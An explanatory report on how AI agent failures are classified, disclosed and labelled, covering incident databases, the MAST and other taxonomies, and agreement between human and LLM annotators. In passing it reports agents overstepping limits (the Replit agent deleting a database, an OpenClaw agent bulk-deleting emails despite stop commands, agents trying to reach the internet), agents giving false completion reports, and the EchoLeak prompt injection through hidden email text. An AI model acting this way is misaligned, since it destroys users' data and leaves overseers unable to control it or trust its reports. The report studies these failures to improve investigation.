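The definition also applies regardless of why an agent breached its limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. An agent can do that by misunderstanding a restriction or by writing a plan to evade it.

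### What incident databases record

Most incidents reach the public through news reports. The two best-known collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), depend on these reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what such sources can and can't supply.

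The OECD starts from harm. For an event to count as an *AI incident*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

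A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. AISI's 19 actions would probably be a hazard under these definitions, but the US agencies' definition makes them a control incident.

AIID sorts events by the sector where the system was in use, the type of harm, the area of risk (privacy and security, for example), and whether the event happened during development or after deployment. Its entries also name the organisations alleged to have built and deployed the system, and the people harmed. News articles usually contain these facts, and the categories are useful for spotting trends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites large studies that use such databases to look for recurring harms or to compare the risks developers expected with the harm that occurred.

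Such fields mostly leave out how an incident happened. For the Hugging Face attack, they could record a software company, a breach of security, and the names of OpenAI and Hugging Face. They would not show that the tasks were impossible, that the agents treated a nonexistent check as a threat, or that staff had let an earlier run continue. Huang also describes a case in which a researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them in bulk and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. In both this case and the Replit case, someone lost data that an agent had no permission to delete. But Huang reports that OpenClaw's memory system had dropped the instruction to wait, and gives no comparable explanation for the Replit agent. Fixing a memory system that drops instructions may not help with an agent that still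 has the instruction and breaks it.

AIID has a method for inferring technical causes from public information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The recorded cause is "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. An investigator with access to the developer's records might have been able to tell whether the bias came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

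They also cite a comparison of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking triggered one, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A database could record the same harm and the same technical cause for both, although an engineer would look for the fault in different places.

### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues borrow from the way that aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and match each group to the records that could confirm it. The calendar run illustrates all three:

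| Type of factor | What it includes | In the calendar run | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, the developer's standing instructions, the program around the model | Nothing stopped the agent from resending a rejected call | Standing instructions, version history, logs of the surrounding program |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent receives | The tool description lacked the date format | The user's request, tool documentation, tool errors |
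| Cognitive | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent didn't change its call after the error | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

A single failure can have a factor in every row. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws in an agent's visible behaviour and don't assume that the model thinks as a person does. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

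One test case for the scheme is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot through hidden instructions in an email. Public advisories describe what happened, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or identified it as suspect and followed it anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

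Publishing all of that would expose users' private information and help attackers. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend two levels of disclosure. The incident report should give the exact model and system version, a description of the tools, and the non-sensitive parts of the log. Developers should keep the complete logs and details of training and system changes, and show them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to re-run the event.

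METR had much of this evidence but no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevented outsiders from repeating the run. The US agencies try to allow for both containment and repeat runs by asking organisations to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Even with the right model, a repeat may not show the same failure, because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem and called for common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

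The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace causes further back than its own did. METR proposes that independent researchers examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

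Unsafe supervision and organisational practices are awkward to place as causes in Ezell and colleagues' scheme. The aviation system they cite has a separate level for each, but their three groups describe the agent and its surroundings. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue doesn't fit easily into any of the three.

### How much companies disclose

Manifold Security has tried to measure how much of this information companies publish. It is a vendor of AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the impression that agent incidents are common and poorly explained. By 30 October 2026, its ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator had not intended. They occurred between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports the main results:

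| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from the agent's first action to disclosure | 70 days |
| Root cause fully disclosed | 24% of incidents (about 14 of 59) |
| Exact model and version disclosed | 12% of incidents (about 7 of 59) |

If the ledger is roughly right, most disclosures omit even the model and version, the simplest items that Ezell and colleagues ask for. The figure for root causes is less certain because it depends on how Manifold interpreted "fully". OpenAI and METR published two long reports on one incident and still disagree about the motive.

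The median depends on which date counts as the start of an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident ten days after the compromise on 11 July, but 74 days after 8 May, when an agent in training first tried to reach the internet through the same kind of internal service. The ledger also leaves out incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. An incident from August 2026 could be in it by the end of October only if the company disclosed it within about three months, so the typical delay may well be longer than 70 days.

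Evidence can be lost during long delays. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a violation of its rules. A company that knows about an incident can save its logs in time, but a customer or another company that first hears of it on day 70 may ask for records that were deleted after 30 days.

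## Why does one failure fit several categories?

A failure can fit several categories because a category usually describes one aspect of a failure, and most failures have several. Two investigators with a complete log can therefore agree on every event in a run and still choose different labels.

### One symptom, three causes

The failed tool call that Li and colleagues use as an illustration has three versions. The user sees much the same symptom in each, but the labels and the likely fixes differ:

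| Cause | Responsibility | Type | Where to look for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented an argument | Agentic | Tool misuse | How the agent chooses tools and fills in arguments |
| The outside service was down | Non-agentic | External API or tool failure | The service, its login details and its monitoring |
| The service sent a malformed reply and the agent didn't check it | Possibly mixed | Not given | The format of replies and the agent's checks |

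All three failures happen at the execution stage, and the first two also involve the same capability, actuation. Stage and capability can't separate the agent's mistake from the outage, but responsibility and type can.

The agent's reaction to a failed call may add another label. If the agent keeps retrying without using the error message, Li and colleagues label this a self-regulation failure, regardless of why the first call failed. A run with an outage and forty identical retries therefore contains both an external failure and an agentic one, and a user's complaint that "the agent got stuck on a tool call" describes both.

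### The Replit incident in three schemes

A single incident can also receive many labels. The Replit agent deleted a production database, invented user records and gave a false answer about recovery. The codes below were assigned for this report, using public accounts of the incident without an execution trace. Those for Li and colleagues' scheme are based on the names of the failure types, because the full definitions are in a separate codebook.

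| Event | MAST | Li and colleagues | Microsoft, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | Disobey task specification | Agentic, execution; constraint modelling failure or unsafe code execution | Hallucination, excessive agency, or putting an objective before safety |
| The invented records | Task derailment, if nobody wanted them | Agentic, execution; type unclear | Hallucination |
| The false answer, if the agent never looked for a backup | No or incomplete verification | Agentic, execution | Hallucination |
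| The false answer, if the agent had found a backup | Reasoning-action mismatch | Agentic, final answer | Hallucination, at a stretch |

A trace might remove some of this uncertainty, but the deletion, the invented records and the false answer would still be three different failures. An annotator who could give the whole incident only one label would have to ignore two of them.

The schemes also count the incident differently. MAST's annotators label a whole trace, so they would record one run with about three failure modes. Li and colleagues would split the same run into three episodes with one fault each. A tester using Microsoft's categories could put everything under hallucination, which is defensible but does little to help someone protect a database.

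### The everyday labels in each taxonomy

The next table places the four everyday labels in the same three taxonomies. The matches are again the author's own and mostly approximate. An empty cell means no category fits.

| Label | MAST | Li and colleagues | Microsoft, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | | Tool misuse | Excessive agency, if the call works but does too much |
| Looping | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | Self-regulation during execution, for retries that ignore an error | Resource exhaustion, if an attacker causes it |
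| False completion | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | The stage where the defect entered, or the final answer if the earlier work was correct | Hallucination |
| Leakage | | The codes for the action that exposed the data | Capability or architecture disclosure, for the system's own design |

None of the four everyday labels matches a single category in all three taxonomies. False completion matches three modes in MAST because those modes describe how the agent came to be wrong, while the everyday label describes what the agent claimed. Li and colleagues have no separate dimension for harm, so they would code the calendar agent's leak by the action that caused it.

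A taxonomy can also omit a familiar failure because its makers had different systems in mind. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers agents that work for different people, and its taxonomy has no counterpart to MAST's step repetition. The paper argues that step repetition requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong, since the calendar agent repeated its call four times without any other agent contributing to the repetition.

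The same paper makes the better point that whether an act counts as a failure can depend on whom the agent works for, since an act can be loyal to one person and fail another. Information withholding is a likely example. MAST treats it as a failure when an agent keeps useful information from another agent, but an agent working for a firm is right to keep the firm's price limit from a supplier's agent.

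### Categories that mix symptoms with causes

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the same surface behaviour in their traces can have different causes. When an agent lacks information it needs, another agent may have withheld it (information withholding), the agent may have disregarded it (ignored other agent's input), or it may have been lost from the conversation history (loss of conversation history). An annotator who sees only that the information is missing could justify choosing any of the three modes.

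A single cause can also appear under several failure modes. *LumiMAS* links hallucination to conversation reset, task derailment and reasoning-action mismatch, and indirect prompt injection to at least five MAST modes. If a taxonomy had a category for hallucination alongside those modes, as some industry checklists do, every derailment that began with a hallucination would fit two categories.

A broad category name can hide the same problem. Soni's *ToolFailBench* divides tool-use failures into four modes: the agent skips a tool it needs, ignores the result, fabricates an output, or uses a tool unnecessarily. Skipping a tool and ignoring its result can look much the same in the final answer. The benchmark's 1,000 tasks therefore include some where the tool returns a value the model wouldn't guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the result. None of the four modes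 quite matches what Li and colleagues call tool misuse, since an agent that ignores a result may have chosen the right tool and given it the right arguments.

### Failures that lead to further failures

In the calendar run, the malformed date led to the repeated calls, and the unchanged entry made the final report false. Each label correctly describes a different moment in the run, and a longer run gives such a chain of failures more time to grow. Cemri, Pan and Stoica call this pattern in the weakest model's runs on IT-Bench "cascading collapse".

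Cemri, Pan and Stoica also distinguish fatal failure modes from benign ones, which can occur in a run that still succeeds. A list of all the modes in a failed run may therefore include both the one that made it fail and others that didn't affect the result.

### Definitions with unclear borders

Some overlaps would remain even if every failure were isolated and annotators knew its cause. Sebin and colleagues report that agents on IT-Bench "declare victory" without checking the facts, and code this as "incorrect verification". By MAST's definitions, that mode covers agents that check their work badly, while agents that don't check at all belong under "no or incomplete verification". Which mode applies depends on whether rereading one's own answer counts as a check, and this isn't clear from the modes' names.

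An endless loop can also fit more than one category. Sebin and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 often stopped just before solving a task or looped indefinitely, and they describe both as difficulty in recognising when a task is done. MAST places premature termination under task verification and unawareness of termination conditions under system design. An annotator who focuses on the repeated actions could also label the loop as step repetition.

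Sometimes a failure fits the nearest category only because someone has broadened the category's definition. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimate probabilities and, in one case, become anchored to a midpoint as they seek consensus. The paper acknowledges that no single MAST mode matches this case cleanly and picks 2.4 as the closest, describing that mode as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. But MAST defines 2.4 as information withholding, so anyone who later counted published examples of that mode would include a case in which no agent withheld anything.

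### How overlap changes the percentages

Suppose that 100 runs fail. In 40 of them the agent only loops, in 30 it only fails to verify its work, and in 30 it does both. The annotators agree about every run, and the results still depend on how they count:

| Method | Looping | Lack of verification |
|---|---|---|
| One primary label, with looping tested first | 70% | 30% |
| One primary label, with verification tested first | 40% | 60% |
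| Share of all labels | 54% | 46% |
| Share of runs in which the failure occurs | 70% | 60% |

If annotators look for looping first, they assign all 30 runs with both failures to looping, which then has 40 + 30 = 70 primary labels. If they look for missing verification first, they assign those 30 runs to missing verification, and looping has only 40. The order of the checks therefore changes which failure appears more common.

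When a run can have several labels, the total is 130 labels, with 70 for looping and 60 for lack of verification. Looping makes up 54% of the labels (70/130) but occurs in 70% of the runs. MAST's published percentages are also shares of labels, so readers can't compare them directly with Li and colleagues' primary labels.

All of these methods are valid. A developer who wants to know how many runs need a loop detector needs the share of runs, while primary labels are convenient for dividing up repair work because each run goes to only one team. But a figure such as "looping: 54%" is ambiguous unless the report names the method.

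### MAST's correlation study

In an earlier version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues used correlations to examine how often MAST's labels occur together. Correlations run from −1 to 1. A positive value means that a trace with one label is more likely than other traces to have the second, and 0 means that the labels are unrelated.

The correlations between MAST's three broad categories ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, while those between individual modes went up to 0.63. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two labels have in common, which is about 10% for the most closely related categories and 40% for the most closely related modes. The three categories are therefore largely distinct, but at least one pair of modes often occurs together.

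However, a low or negative correlation between two categories doesn't prove that they exclude one another, because correlation also depends on how many runs have neither failure. In the 100 failed runs, looping and lack of verification occur together 30 times, but their correlation is −0.53 because every run without one failure has the other. If the researcher adds 100 successful runs with neither failure, the correlation rises to +0.21, although the definitions and the 30 shared runs stay the same.

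A high correlation is also hard to interpret. The two modes with a correlation of 0.63 may have definitions that cover the same behaviour, or one may usually lead to the other. They may also be largely unrelated but both common in runs by the same weak model. A more direct test would be to ask annotators whether both definitions fit the same passage of a trace. If they fit only different passages, the definitions are probably clear and the run contains two failures.

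### Six clusters from 27 papers

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tried to combine the existing categories in one taxonomy. They listed every failure category in 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks, including MAST's 14 modes, and got more than sixty. They then merged and split groups of categories until they had six clusters, each meant to represent a separate stage between an agent's reasoning and its action, with as little overlap as possible:

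1. errors in calling tools and filling in their arguments
2. failures in planning and in meeting several constraints together
3. decline over long tasks as context accumulates
4. poor coordination between agents
5. safety and security failures, under attack or with unclear instructions
6. problems with the validity of the measurement

One failure can fit more than one cluster. The first cluster includes redundant tool calls, one of seven error types in the ToolScan benchmark, while the third includes software agents that repeat failed calls as a conversation grows. An annotator who finds a repeated call in the trace of a long run could justify either cluster.

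Planning failures overlap with the same two clusters. Albayaydh and colleagues name three causes of failure on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips: the agent loses sight of the overall task, doesn't call the right tool at the right step, or loses track of constraints as their number grows. All three are in the planning cluster, although the second concerns a tool and the third resembles the decline in cluster three.

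When a request is missing details, agents often make up a value for a tool's argument instead of asking the user for it. Albayaydh and colleagues discuss this failure under tool calls, but it could also fit their fifth cluster, which covers unclear instructions. In MAST, it would probably count as a failure to ask for clarification.

These overlaps are hard to avoid because the clusters are based on different things. The first is based on a type of action, the third on the length of a task, the fourth on the number of agents, and the fifth on the conditions in which they work. If several agents worked for hours on a vague request and one of them called the wrong tool, their failure could fit all four. The sixth cluster covers faults in the tests rather than in the agents, such as solutions that leaked into a benchmark. Albayaydh and colleagues match MAST's three categories to clusters four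 and six, apparently because one of MAST's categories concerns verification, but an agent that fails to check its work is a different problem from a benchmark that scores the work wrongly.

Albayaydh and colleagues find it reassuring that separate research teams arrived at similar distinctions. This agreement suggests that the failures are real and recurrent, but the categories can still overlap. The clusters work well as an index to the literature, which is close to what they were made for, since Albayaydh and colleagues sorted published categories instead of individual failures. They acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

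### Several labels

The most direct remedy is to record every category that applies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* provides this data for 1,242 traces, with the LLM judge marking each of the 14 modes present or absent. Readers can use it to calculate the share of runs with a given mode, that mode's share of all modes marked present, or the counts that result from keeping only one mode per run under any order of precedence.

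The price is more work per trace, and someone assigning repairs still has to decide where to start.

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) therefore used both methods, giving each failed run one primary MAST mode and also recording all the modes that occurred. They were testing ARIA, a program that decides when a cheap model should consult a stronger one during a task. On a benchmark of software repairs, verification modes were the primary label for 86% of failures when the cheap model worked alone and 34% with ARIA. The most common primary label with ARIA was "ignored other agent's input", at 58%.

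This result would be hard to interpret if each run had only a primary label. Suppose the stronger model advises running the tests and the cheap model doesn't run them. The run fits both the ignored-input and verification labels. If an annotator chooses ignored input, the run drops out of the verification count even though neither model ran the tests. Some of the fall from 86% to 34% could therefore come from relabelling.

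A rough check using the success rates shows that relabelling can't explain the whole drop in verification failures. In 150 runs per method, the cheap model alone had about 106 verification failures among 123 failed runs. With ARIA, it had 26 among 78, plus about 45 cases of ignored input. Even if all 45 also lacked verification, the total would be 71, well below 106. The additional labels, which Sowietzki and colleagues report separately, can show how much of the drop is genuine.

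### Separate dimensions

Separate dimensions work best when a list mixes symptoms with causes. For the failed tool call, an annotator can record both the symptom (an execution failure) and the cause (an outage) instead of choosing between them. Li and colleagues describe their stages and capabilities as intentionally independent, so a reasoning failure, for example, can occur while the agent is planning or writing its answer.

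Five stages, six capabilities and 65 types give 5 × 6 × 65 = 1,950 possible combinations, more than the 1,196 GitHub episodes. Many combinations make no sense, but even the sensible ones will often contain too few cases for a reliable percentage. Each extra dimension also adds a judgment on which annotators can disagree.

Categories can still overlap within a single dimension. The Replit deletion plausibly fits two types in Li and colleagues' scheme, since running a destructive command and disregarding a constraint are both mechanisms. The annotator then has to apply both labels or use a rule to choose between them.

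### Boundary rules

Li and colleagues rely on such rules, the most important of which is to choose the earliest responsible stage. If an agent misunderstands the goal and so gives a wrong answer, the failure belongs to goal interpretation. If the agent does the work correctly but summarises it badly, the failure belongs to the final answer. Other rules separate decisions from actions and memory from monitoring. Annotators choose the most specific failure type that the evidence supports.

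The rules probably helped. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which Li and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguous boundaries and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. They revised the codebook and the rules before the main coding.

But a rule can produce a consistent answer without capturing the whole failure. In the calendar run, an annotator with the tool's documentation could trace the wrong meeting time to the missing date format. An annotator with only the trace would probably start from the first malformed call, because the fallback is the first visible sign of trouble. They would code the same failure differently because they had different records. Both codes would leave out that the agent told its manager something false, which the manager would most want to know.

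Li and colleagues haven't estimated how many of their episodes involve more than one stage or capability, or tested how much their percentages would change if those episodes had a different primary label.

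## Do different annotators assign the same label?

Boundary rules should help two people choose the same category for the same failure. Researchers test this with kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Three studies add to the tests reported for MAST and the other taxonomies. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from two language models. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied mistakes in mathematical reasoning rather than agent failures, but looked closely at why a language model and people disagree.

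| Study | Annotators | Sample | What they labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Three experts | 15 traces in three rounds | MAST modes | 0.88 in the final rounds |
| Cemri and colleagues | People using the finished taxonomy | Traces from two unseen systems | MAST modes | 0.79 |
| Cemri and colleagues | LLM judge and experts | Traces labelled by experts | MAST modes | 0.77 |
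| Li and colleagues | Pilot annotators | Pilot sample | Types, stages and capabilities | About 0.3–0.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Two people | 150 GitHub episodes | Responsibility | 0.71 |
| | | | Stage | 0.69 |
| | | | Capability | 0.67 |
| | | | Type | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | Two people | 80 literature records | The same four codes | 0.61–0.79 |
| Shi and colleagues | Human annotators | About 200 failed runs | 12 rubrics | 0.66 |
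| Shi and colleagues | LLM judge and human labels | About 200 failed runs | 12 rubrics | 0.51 |
| Luan and colleagues | Three people | 536 failed runs | Primary category | 0.62 |
| | | | Repeated or stalled progress | 0.37 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two language models | Runs from six tasks | Failure mode | 0.23–0.64 |
| Beesetty | Two people | 121 wrong answers | One reasoning failure | 0.66 |
| Beesetty | LLM judge and one of the people | 142 wrong answers | One reasoning failure | 0.09 |

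These scores can't be used to rank the taxonomies, because kappa also depends on how common each category is, how many categories there are, and how much the annotators practised together.

### Agreement on 15 traces

MAST's 0.88 is the highest score in the table, but it is weak evidence of how well new annotators would agree. The three experts held discussions between rounds, so they probably shared interpretations that the written definitions don't contain. They had also already changed or removed the failure modes that caused disagreement.

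Fifteen traces are too few to test agreement on the rarer modes. If a mode occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that none of the 15 traces contains it. Annotators can then agree perfectly that the mode is absent without having to recognise it.

The 0.79 on two unseen systems is a better guide because nobody had adjusted the definitions to those traces, though the annotators may not have been new. Later papers can make the 0.88 look stronger than it is. For example, *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) quotes it in the same sentence as the 150 traces behind the taxonomy, so a reader could easily conclude that the experts had all labelled the full 150.

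After their low-scoring pilot, Li and colleagues brought in a second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science. The annotator practised on separate cases, then labelled the test sample without seeing the earlier labels or any output from a language model. An outsider who adopts the taxonomy would be in a similar position, except that most outsiders won't get training from its makers.

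The resulting kappa of 0.65 for failure type is respectable with 65 types to choose from, but it implies that the two annotators chose different types for roughly three episodes in ten, based on how common each type is on GitHub. They also reviewed 50 steps that contained no failure, but the paper gives no separate score for these, so the published figures don't show how well people agree on whether something is a failure.

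### Why people disagree about loops

Luan and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over every pair of annotators and corrects for chance, so it can be used with three or more annotators. They derived four categories from MAST: breaking a task constraint, repeating steps or stalling, leaving a runtime problem unresolved, and inconsistency between plan, action and outcome. Annotators could assign several categories to a run but had to choose one as primary.

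Three of the categories scored between 0.69 and 0.72, but repeated or stalled progress scored only 0.37. Pairs of annotators agreed on it in 79% of runs, but given how often they used the label, they would have agreed in about 67% by chance.

The score is low because it is hard to decide which repetitions count, even though a repeated call is one of the easiest things to find in a log. Luan and colleagues count a repetition only after the trace shows that the current plan can't succeed. They exclude a single justified retry and any retry that brings new information or a real improvement to the plan. They include cases where the agent does much the same thing in different words.

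The calendar agent sent the same invalid date five times. The second call might pass as a justified retry, but the later ones clearly would not, because the tool had rejected the date as invalid. If the tool had returned "server busy" instead, annotators would have to judge how many attempts were reasonable, and they could choose different numbers without misreading the trace.

The labelling procedure may have added to the problem. Annotators had to locate each failure at the earliest step where someone could have acted on it, and assign the categories that the evidence at that step supported. A loop spans several steps, and its first step often looks like an ordinary action.

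A fourth annotator then reviewed every run and set the final labels, and could overrule the other three. The final labels include repeated or stalled progress in 288 runs (54%), 86 of which had not received that label from any of the first three annotators. The agreement figures imply that those three had used it in only about 21% of their judgements, so its published frequency depends heavily on the fourth annotator's judgement.

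The agreement figures for primary categories raise a similar doubt. Any two annotators chose the same primary category in 90% of runs, but kappa was only 0.62. That combination is possible only if they gave one category more than 80% of the primary labels. Yet in the final data, no category is primary in more than 38% of runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Labeling failures by a fixed rule in a program avoids disagreement between annotators. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents perform equally well when the same tools are presented in different but equivalent ways. Its program labels every failed run that reaches the turn limit as *livelock*, the paper's term for an agent that loops without committing to an action. But this rule misses an agent that repeats itself and then gives up before the limit, and it includes a slow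 agent that was still making progress when it ran out of turns.

### How often LLM judges are wrong

Cemri and colleagues report an accuracy of 94% for MAST's judge, as well as the kappa of 0.77. The accuracy makes the judge look more reliable than it is, because most modes are absent from most traces. The judge's other scores imply that for every 100 occurrences the experts found, it finds 77 and adds about 15 that they did not. An accuracy of 94% then implies about 518 cases in which the judge and the experts agree that a mode is absent.

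| | Experts: present | Experts: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 77 | 15 |
| Judge: absent | 23 | 518 |

A judge that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of 84% on these cases and a kappa of 0. The actual judge does much better, but about one in six of the occurrences it reports is absent from the experts' labels, and it misses almost a quarter of those the experts labeled.

Anyone who reuses the taxonomy with a different judge has to check again whether the judge's labels agree with human labels. Sowietzki and colleagues did this when they tested ARIA, a program that lets a cheap model consult a stronger one, partly because their judge belonged to the same model family as the stronger model. The judge's primary label matched the human one exactly in 35 of 40 failed runs (87.5%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%.

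Shi and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the human labels less well than people agreed with each other (0.51 against 0.66). The judge then labelled about 6,000 runs. A large sample reduces the influence of chance on the totals, but it doesn't correct consistent errors, such as those the judge would make if it misread a rubric.

#### Two models as annotators

BenchTrace tests whether agents learn from their past failures in text adventures, household simulations, shopping and similar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the failures in 1,821 recorded runs. Their agreement on the failure mode, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 on BabyAI, where agents move around a grid, to 0.64 on a shopping task.

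Even these scores leave out some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues calculated kappa only for failures that both models had marked as central to the outcome and had placed at largely the same steps. If one model marked a serious failure and the other marked none, the disagreement didn't lower the score. Both models also started from the same program-generated draft labels, which may have made their answers more similar.

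The paper attributes the low scores on BabyAI and the text adventures in Jericho to their more complex lists of failure modes. The length of the lists alone can't be the reason, because Jericho has six modes and a kappa of 0.30, while a set of science experiments has 15 modes and a kappa of 0.53. The definitions or the runs may be harder to interpret. Human experts resolved the conflicts over central failures before the data were used, so the low kappas apply to the models' first labels rather than the finished dataset.

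*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, gave three further judges the system's final answer and the correct one. The judges had the same definitions and input but still disagreed about the detailed reason for some failures. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a final answer often contains little evidence of how the agents reached it.

#### Checking rules against models

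Liu and colleagues used three language models to check a program's labels for 150 failed runs. They removed the labels and asked each model to choose among the same seven failure modes. At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the runs.

The program assigned two of the modes to 45 of the 150 runs, but none of the models chose either mode. The program identifies those two from technical records that the models did not receive, so the result does not show whether its labels were right. On the other five modes, the program's label matched the models' majority label in 77% of the runs that had one. Liu and colleagues note that this is an audit against other language models, not human validation. They use the labels only to compare overall distributions, not to interpret single runs.

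Agreement between a person and a model can also be misleadingly high. When labeling GitHub failure types, Li and colleagues' main annotator agreed with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.81 but with the second human annotator at only 0.65. The researchers had used a language model to propose candidate labels, which may have influenced the main annotator, while the second annotator worked without them. Li and colleagues sensibly treat the agreement with the model only as supporting evidence.

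### A judge with the wrong instructions

When a judge and a person disagree, the category may be too vague for anyone to apply, or the judge may be applying it badly. A single comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but Beesetty's study could because a second group of people labelled the same answers.

The study first compared twelve models on school mathematics problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each answer for evidence of several kinds of failure. The main one was *compositional collapse*, in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. For example, it might work out how many items to exclude and then fail to subtract them.

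Native speakers of the eleven languages checked 179 of the answers. They almost always agreed with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93). For the 142 answers that they considered wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The results were:

| | Person: collapse | Person: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
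| Judge: no collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 72 of 142 answers (51%). Chance alone would have produced 46% agreement, so kappa was only 0.09. Most researchers would probably have concluded from this that compositional collapse was too subjective to measure.

#### The second group of people

A second native speaker of each language then labelled the same 142 answers without seeing the first reviewer's labels or the judge's. The second reviewers marked 21 answers as unclear. On the remaining 121, the two groups of reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.66, but neither group's kappa with the judge was above 0.10. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the judge's labels were more likely to be the problem.

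Beesetty next gave the same model the human reviewers' exact instructions. On the 106 answers for which both gave a definite label, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. This is almost the level of agreement between people, so the model was already able to apply the category.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The human definition covered only details that a model had noticed, while the judge's also covered details the model had invented. The judge had to search every answer for evidence of several failures, which may have made it more likely to find some. Only the human annotators had a worked example. The judge was also told to compare each answer with the reference solution. The experiment changed all four at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most.

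Part of the disagreement came from faulty problems. In two of them, the English text said one character's puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left this out, so the translated text supported an answer of 11% while the reference answer was 89%. Of the 32 answers to these translations that were marked wrong, the judge labeled 27 as collapse, even though the models had never been given the detail about the spots. The two groups of people labeled four and eight as collapse.

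The study covers one category and only eight basic problem structures. Both groups of people also saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because it gave them the same narrow reading. The study is still a reason to be cautious about discarding categories that a judge handles badly. For example, some of the six rubrics that Shi and colleagues merged into "Others" may be sound categories that nobody has yet worded well.

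### Which comparisons survive

Beesetty defends failure taxonomies by pointing out that two annotators can disagree about which runs contain a failure and still find it equally often. For example, MAST's judge makes 38 errors in the table above but reports 92 occurrences where the experts found 100, because its false alarms offset many of its misses.

Whether the errors cancel depends on how common the failure is. Suppose the judge makes errors at the same rates for every mode, finding 77% of real occurrences and raising a false alarm in 2.8% of the other cases. In 1,000 runs, its totals would be:

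| Runs that really contain the failure | Found | False alarms | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| 160 | 123 | 24 | 147 |
| 400 | 308 | 17 | 325 |

The judge would report the rare failure more than three times as often as it occurs, so most of those reports would be false. It would report the common one too seldom. It would still rank the three in the correct order, but it could easily rank two rare modes in the wrong order. MAST's figures are therefore good evidence that step repetition is more common than information withholding in its collection, but poor evidence of how the rarest modes rank.

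Comparing how often the same failure occurs in two systems is safer if the judge has the same error rates on both. With the error rates above, real frequencies of 20% and 30% would appear as about 18% and 25%, so the measured difference would be smaller but in the same direction.

A judge that detects failures better in one system than in another can make a comparison between them misleading. If a failure occurs in 30% of runs in both systems, but the judge finds 77% of cases in one and only 57% in the other, perhaps because its traces are longer, the judge will report rates of about 25% and 19%. Someone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the second system fails less often.

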